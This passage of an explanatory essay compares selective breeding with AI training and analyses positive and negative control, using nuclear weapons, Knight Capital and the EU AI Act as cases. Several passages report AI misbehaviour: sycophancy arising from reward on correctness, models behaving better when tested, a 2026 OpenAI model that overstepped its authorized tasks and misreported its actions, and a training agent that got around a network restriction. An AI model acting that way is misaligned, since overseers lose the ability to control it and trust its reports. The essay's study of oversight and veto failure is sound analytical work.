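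Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) point out in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the foxes came from Soviet fur farms, not from the wild. Those farms got their stock from farms in eastern Canada that had been breeding foxes since the late 1800s. Photographs from the 1920s show unusually friendly foxes on Canadian farms, and breeders there had deliberately selected for white markings.

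Lord and colleagues also collected the published frequencies of some of the traits:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The figures for ears are almost the same. The differences in white patches and curled tails are large, but selection for tameness may not have caused them. Both populations were small and came from few founders, so chance could have made some traits more common. For example, in a population with the genetic diversity of 50 breeding animals, a gene variant that starts at a frequency of 10% typically moves by about 9 percentage points over ten generations by chance alone. The researchers could also see the patches and tails, and may have favoured those foxes without realising it. That would be what Darwin called unconscious selection,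 occurring within a programme of methodical selection.

Lord and colleagues found no published evidence that tamer foxes within the selected group are more likely to have white patches, as they should be if the patches were a correlated response to selection for tameness. In rats selected for tameness, white patches and tameness don't seem to be inherited together.

Wright and colleagues, in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of this challenge's points about the foxes' origins but consider its criteria for a domestication trait too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that nobody has yet tested the hypothesis rigorously. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found larger skull differences between wild and farmed foxes than between the tame and unselected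 farmed ones. This supports the challenge, though the samples were small.

The dispute doesn't undermine Belyaev's control over tameness. He bred the foxes for tameness, and they differ from unselected foxes in heritable ways. His choice of founders made this easier because the population already had the trait he was selecting for. The dispute is about whether selecting for tameness also caused the white patches. Comparing one selected population with one unselected population can't settle that. Several separately bred tame populations would be better evidence, because chance is unlikely to push them all in the same direction.

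### Chickens that outgrew their hearts

Commercial chicken breeding provides stronger evidence of side effects. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, the modern industry grew out of a "Chicken of Tomorrow" competition launched in 1945. Breeders have since selected meat chickens, called broilers, for fast growth, large breasts and efficient use of feed.

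*The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cites a comparison by Havenstein and colleagues, in which a 2001 commercial broiler weighed about 2.67 kg at 42 days and a bird from a 1957 line weighed 0.54 kg. Feed had also improved, but Havenstein's team attributed 85–90% of the change to breeding. Breast muscle has increased from about 9% of a five-week-old bird's weight to nearly 18%.

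The muscles grew faster than the organs that supply them with oxygen. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* explains that this mismatch can leave a bird short of oxygen and predispose it to ascites, in which fluid collects in the abdomen as the heart fails. Fast growth doesn't make ascites inevitable, and farm conditions also matter. The birds' legs have suffered too. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported that 27.6% of birds in a survey of British flocks walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, at an average age of 40 days.

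Selection for growth also made broilers fatter, which farmers dislike because fat wastes feed, their largest expense. *Fighting Fat With Fat* reports that breeders have partly suppressed this side effect through more refined selection.

Faster growth also tends to come with poorer reproduction. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* describes how breeding companies work around this by selecting a male line mainly for growth and efficiency, and a separate female line for both reproduction and growth.

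Slower growth would relieve some of the strain on hearts and legs, but it raises feed costs. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* estimates that a bird that reaches 2.2 kg in eight weeks instead of about five would need 27% more feed energy by slaughter. Breeding companies now select for leg and heart health as well as growth, which avoids part of the added cost. How far they take this depends on what they choose to give up for it.

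### Are language models domesticated?

Several writers on AI risk have compared training with breeding. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between developers may subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish behaviour. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that breeders have selected many dogs to be meek and obedient rather than selfish. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, AI models are domesticated, since people decide which models to develop, copy and release.

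Domesticated animals and AI systems aren't necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred dogs to be vicious, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. Selecting for pleasant behaviour can also go wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selecting AI for usefulness makes it submissive and sycophantic, so that it confirms users' unrealistic beliefs.

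The comparison holds well for side effects. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows an equation that George Price devised for evolution. For a trait that one can score from the answers alone, it is:

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to show more of the trait.

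Suppose training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 30% | 36% |
| Correct, disagrees | 20% | 24% |
| Wrong, agrees | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 40% | 32% |

Agreement with the user rose from 40% to 44%, although the reward depended only on correctness, because correct answers happened to agree with the user more often than incorrect ones did.

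Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, and the equation closely matched this change.

The equation is less useful for steering than the breeder's equation, because calculating ω requires the model after the training step. It explains a change that has already happened, whereas the dairy farmer can predict the next generation from an earlier one. The experiment's side effect was also easier to foresee than most, because following a suggestion that is usually right is a good way to earn the reward, especially for a model that is bad at arithmetic.

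Breeders and developers both select by results. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even AI systems whose reproduction humans control can go wrong, because people will judge them by their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but replies that breeders judged dogs the same way for millennia.

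His reply shows that selection can work without an understanding of the mechanism, at least for traits that appear often enough to notice, but it doesn't address rare failures. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. After release, the model might have ten million conversations a day and show the fault in about 100 of them. Breeders faced hidden faults too, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. But a developer can give a faulty model to millions of people in a day, much faster than people can plant a bad potato variety.

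### Where the comparison fails

A breeder has to wait for useful variation and then choose among the animals she has, whereas an optimiser uses gradient descent to calculate which way to adjust each of a model's parameters. The next version of the model also keeps what the last one learned, but a cow's calves don't inherit the effects of her good feed.

Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding, because it selects among answers the model produces. Soubki and colleagues point out that if none of the possible answers shows a trait, selection can't make it more common, just as a breeder can't select for a trait that none of her animals carries. Unlike breeders, developers can get around this limit by writing examples of the behaviour they want.

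Developers can change a model's objective and see the result within days or weeks, or return to a saved copy. Breeders can change their goals, but they have to wait for new generations, and restoring an old type is easy only if someone has kept the old line going. Developers therefore have more control over known side effects than breeders do, so they have less excuse for leaving them in place.

The third difference works against developers. A fox doesn't know what Belyaev is selecting for, but an advanced model might recognise a test and behave better during it. Boudry and Friederich object that a model would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so the hiding can't explain how selection would produce selfishness. Boudry adds that current models only appear to deceive, because they have no stake in the outcome.

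These are good objections to the claim that AI will evolve selfish drives, but they don't help a developer who relies on the tests. Whether or not a model has motives, its behaviour in tests and its behaviour in use are in effect two traits, and she selects on only the first. The second changes as a correlated response. If both traits have the same spread, a 10-point improvement in tests would produce a 9-point improvement in use at a correlation of 0.9, but only a 2-point improvement at 0.2. She can't learn the correlation from the tests alone.

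The NESS (2026) notes that nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans, so the long record of successful domestication is little evidence of how people would manage one.

### When a side effect becomes part of the choice

Dairy farmers can have guidance control over average milk yield, as Belyaev had over tameness, because they select for it on purpose and check the offspring. They need inherited variation in yield, but they don't need to know which genes are involved.

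If the dairy farmer doesn't know that selecting for milk slows conception, she causes the delay without controlling it. Once she knows, she can select for both milk and fertility, accept less milk, or carry on as before. If she carries on, she is choosing the delay along with the milk. This is true even if the two can't be separated, because she can still decide how much milk and delay to accept together.

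The same applies to broilers. The breeders of the 1950s could hardly have predicted how much they would strain their birds' hearts and legs. Once breeders knew about the problems and could select against them or slow the birds' growth, they partly chose how common the problems became. They could make that choice without wanting lame birds, just as the man at the poisoned pump didn't need to want the household dead. Farmers share the control, because feed, lighting and altitude also affect how many birds fall ill.

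Breeders can control a side effect even when scientists disagree about its cause. The white patches on Belyaev's foxes may have come from selection for tameness, from chance or from the researchers' unnoticed preferences. Whatever the cause, breeders who wanted fewer white patches could have stopped breeding from the foxes that had them.

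## The power to produce an outcome and the power to prevent it

Belyaev could have kept white patches rare among his foxes even if he did not know how to produce them. People who work with nuclear weapons use the term "positive control" for the power to produce a wanted outcome and "negative control" for the power to prevent or stop an unwanted one.

### Always and never

According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*.

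The "always" half matters for deterrence. If an enemy thought a surprise attack could disable the American arsenal, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The United States therefore pays for communications that can survive an attack. The "never" half matters because one accidental explosion could start a war, so some weapons have carried Permissive Action Links, locks that keep the weapon from firing until someone enters a code.

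A measure that strengthens the power to produce an outcome can weaken the power to prevent it, and vice versa. Feaver's example is letting lower-ranking officers launch nuclear weapons without waiting for the president. An enemy could then no longer disable the arsenal by killing a few leaders, but a confused or disobedient officer could start a nuclear war.

Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, warns that writers have used "positive" and "negative" control in several senses. He prefers to ask how much authority leaders keep or delegate. His study of India and Pakistan suggests that armies with more political power set up command systems that respond faster, which may make accidental use of nuclear weapons more likely. Similarly, a platform's launch procedure may depend on whether the growth team or the safety team designed it.

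### Adding a second reviewer

The same trade-off arises when a benefits agency checks its software's decisions. Hypothetically, the software proposes 10,000 debt notices, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer blocks 80% of the wrong notices but also 5% of the correct ones. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and judges independently, the agency can require approval from either reviewer or from both.

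| Who must approve | Correct notices sent | Wrong notices sent |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 8,978 | 360 |
| One reviewer | 8,550 | 200 |
| Both reviewers | 8,123 | 40 |

Requiring both approvals gives the agency more negative control, because it cuts the wrong notices from 200 to 40. But it leaves the agency with less positive control, because the agency fails to send over 400 correct notices that it would otherwise have sent.

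The agency can improve both by hiring a better reviewer. One who blocked 95% of the wrong notices and only 2% of the correct ones would send 8,820 correct notices and 50 wrong ones. Engineers have done something similar with nuclear weapons. A modern warhead has two independent locks, and each opens only to its own complicated signal. Lightning or static electricity is extremely unlikely to produce either signal, so the locks block accidental signals without blocking the proper ones.

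Strict controls can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which superiors impose restrictions so cumbersome that their subordinates find ways around them, possibly without the superiors' knowledge. If every change to a ranking weight needs an executive's signature, engineers may start making similar changes through settings that don't need one.

### The driver who lets the car roll

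An operator often leaves a system alone because it is doing what she wants. Frankfurt described a similar case in 1978, which Di Nucci quotes in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*. A driver whose car is coasting downhill is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt says the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because he is prepared to intervene and is "in a position to do so more or less effectively".

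Fischer's driver with the hidden steering fault could not prevent the outcome, but she has guidance control because she is steering. The coasting driver is only standing ready to brake or steer. If his brakes and steering had failed without his knowing, he would have had no more control than a passenger, although he might still be responsible for letting the car roll in the first place.

This fits Fischer's view that John was not responsible for failing to save the drowning child, because he could not have saved the child. When someone's part in an outcome was letting it happen, it matters to his responsibility whether he could have stopped it.

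| Driver | Can make the car go right | Can stop it going right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver, steering or coasting | Yes | Yes |
| Fischer's driver with the hidden fault | Yes | No |
| Instructor who has only a brake pedal | No | Yes |
| Coasting driver whose controls have failed | No | No |

Someone who can both produce and prevent an outcome has regulative control over whether it happens. The instructor has a narrower kind, because once the learner starts to turn right, the instructor can allow or stop the turn but can't choose a different route. An executive who can only approve or reject launches is limited in the same way.

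An engineer who sets a weight herself does not need a working veto to have guidance control, but a supervisor who only watches an automated system does.

Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's account of the coasting driver undermines Frankfurt's more famous case of Jones and Black. If acting requires guidance, Jones does not act when Black takes over his brain, because he can no longer adjust or prevent anything. Jones could therefore have avoided *doing* the deed, even though it would still have happened. One possible reply is that Black might intervene only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to steer the car onto an exit and then lets the driver carry on.

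Di Nucci's argument matters less for the manager whose chief executive would have imposed engagement ranking anyway, because the manager could clearly have refused to choose it herself.

### A veto that nobody has used

Di Nucci remarks in a footnote that, on Frankfurt's account of guidance, Black seems to take part in what Jones does even though Black never intervenes. By the same reasoning, the chief executive took part in the manager's decision by being ready to reverse it.

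Suppose somebody buys lunch at the same café every day out of habit, without comparing prices. If the price doubled, she would notice and go elsewhere. Her concern for money doesn't send her to the café, but it would take over if the habit became expensive. Philip Pettit calls this virtual control, and argues that such a factor can explain why a pattern of behaviour is resilient (Pettit 2000).

In *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, Hindriks (2021) summarises Pettit's theory of social institutions as the view that rules explain why people's regular behaviour persists and self-interest explains why it is resilient. Hindriks questions whether the evidence supports such a neat division, but it works well enough for the manager and the chief executive. The manager's reasons explain why the product got engagement ranking, and the chief executive's readiness to overrule her explains why the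 product would have got it anyway.

An unused veto can therefore be a form of control, but the absence of vetoes is poor evidence of control. An executive who has approved 500 launches in a row may have seen 500 good proposals, or she may approve everything. If 10 of the launches were harmful and she independently had a 65% chance of blocking each one, the chance that she would miss all 10 is about 1 in 36,000. Someone who knows that several of the launches did harm should suspect that the veto doesn't work.

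A more direct check is to slip faulty proposals in among the real ones and count how many she blocks. Similarly, the American military assesses positive control by measuring the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*.

### What a working veto needs

For a veto to prevent harm, somebody must:

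1. notice the problem;
2. decide to stop the system while there is still time;
3. have the authority to stop it;
4. have a way of stopping it that takes effect.

Suppose a supervisor has full authority over an automated system. She notices 90% of serious faults. When she notices one, she decides in time to stop the system in 80% of cases. When she gives the order, the stop takes effect in 90% of cases. The probability that she prevents the harm is:

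0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

Each step looks fairly reliable, but more than a third of the faults get through. If she needed authority she didn't have and couldn't get in time, she would stop none of them, however well she did the other steps.

Adding a second supervisor helps, but how much depends on what the two share. If they work entirely independently and either can stop the system, both fail 0.352 × 0.352 ≈ 12% of the time, so they succeed about 88% of the time. If they rely on the same alarm and the same stop button, only their decisions are independent. The success rate is then 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.9 ≈ 78%, and adding more supervisors could not raise it above 81%.

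Chin and colleagues list failures that could lower each of these figures. Measurements can be distorted, too coarse, or too late. The person in charge may be unable to decide, or may apply a rigid rule to a case it doesn't fit. An intervention can come at the wrong time or act on the wrong part of the system.

Some designs don't rely on a person to stop the system. A nuclear warhead contains "weaklinks", components that fail early in a fire or a crash, disabling the weapon before its locks can give way. Starting the weapon still requires a person, who has to enter a signal that opens one of the locks and can't be stored in the weapon. Automating only the stop suits any system in which a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken start.

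### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

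In late July, Knight had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with the flag arrived, seven servers processed them correctly and the eighth started running Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and automatically stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't check that Power Peg still worked, so the eighth server kept sending orders long after it should have stopped.

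Power Peg handled 212 customer orders. The router turned these into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short.

| What a veto needs | What happened at Knight |
|---|---|
| Noticing | From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30 |
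| Deciding in time | Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, so staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading |
| Authority | Technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |
| A stop that takes effect | Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and no firm-wide limit that would block its orders automatically |

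The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool raised no automatic alarm, didn't show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Then an attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which left those servers running Power Peg as well. Stopping the wrong part of a system can do more harm than doing nothing, as it did here. Chin and colleagues describe this sort of misplaced intervention.

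Knight's staff could presumably have disconnected the whole router, SMARS, at any time, so in a minimal sense they had the power to prevent most of the loss. But they didn't know what was wrong, and disconnecting SMARS would also have held up genuine orders. On an ordinary day, it handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Hesitating for a minute or two would have been understandable, but the loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If the loss had built up evenly, a halt after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

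With an automatic limit, they wouldn't have had to make the decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times the limit. Automatic limits weren't new to Knight, which already had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

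Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, far less than the later fault had already cost it.

The SEC thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Like the two reviewers of debt notices, the technician would have slowed Knight down slightly. The delay would have been well worth it for a change made over several days to a router that could trade millions of shares a minute.

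### A model that OpenAI could only withhold

OpenAI had planned to release a language model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it had shelved the release because the model did not meet its standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking first, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

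The model had improved in another respect. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. This is another case of the always/never dilemma, since users want an agent that always finishes the job and never exceeds its instructions, but an agent trained to push past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

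OpenAI had negative control over the release, since it could withhold the model and did. It did not have positive control over the behaviour it wanted, at least not in time for October. It could probably have kept the model within its instructions by making it give up more easily, but the model would then have lost the persistence OpenAI also wanted. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse at staying in scope, which suggests that the company didn't yet know.

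Withholding a model before launch is also the easiest kind of veto. OpenAI had test results, nobody outside the company was using the model yet, and its executives had the authority to cancel. So all four conditions were much easier to meet than in April 2025, when the company took about five days to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o.

Stopping a model that is already running is harder, even inside the company. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September with a different OpenAI model. During training, an agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours more. A delay of that length would have been disastrous at Knight.

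Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protects users from that model, but it doesn't stop the company's own agents from causing harm during tests and training. After the September incident, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and other work with tools for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. That pause was a broader use of negative control, but it delayed useful work as well as dangerous work.

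### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires a form of negative control over AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to intervene in a system's operation or interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

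The Act covers most of what a working veto needs. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. It also mentions the danger that they will trust the system too readily. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no general limit on how quickly a stop must work, and a limit that suited hiring software would be too long for a system that acts as fast as Knight's router.

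The words "in a safe state" matter because switching a system off may be dangerous. Feaver similarly distinguishes a nuclear command system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent". Claimants are usually better off if an agency halts software that recovers debts, but they may go hungry if it halts software that pays benefits. The safe state for the benefits software is probably one in which the last correct payments continue.

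When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration and border control where the law considers the requirement disproportionate. The American military has a similar two-person rule for access to nuclear weapons.

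Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The list of high-risk uses includes decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but not social media feeds in general. A scheme like Robodebt might still escape Article 14, because the Act's preamble says that software which only follows rules written by people should not count as AI, and Robodebt's central rule was to divide a year's pay by 26.
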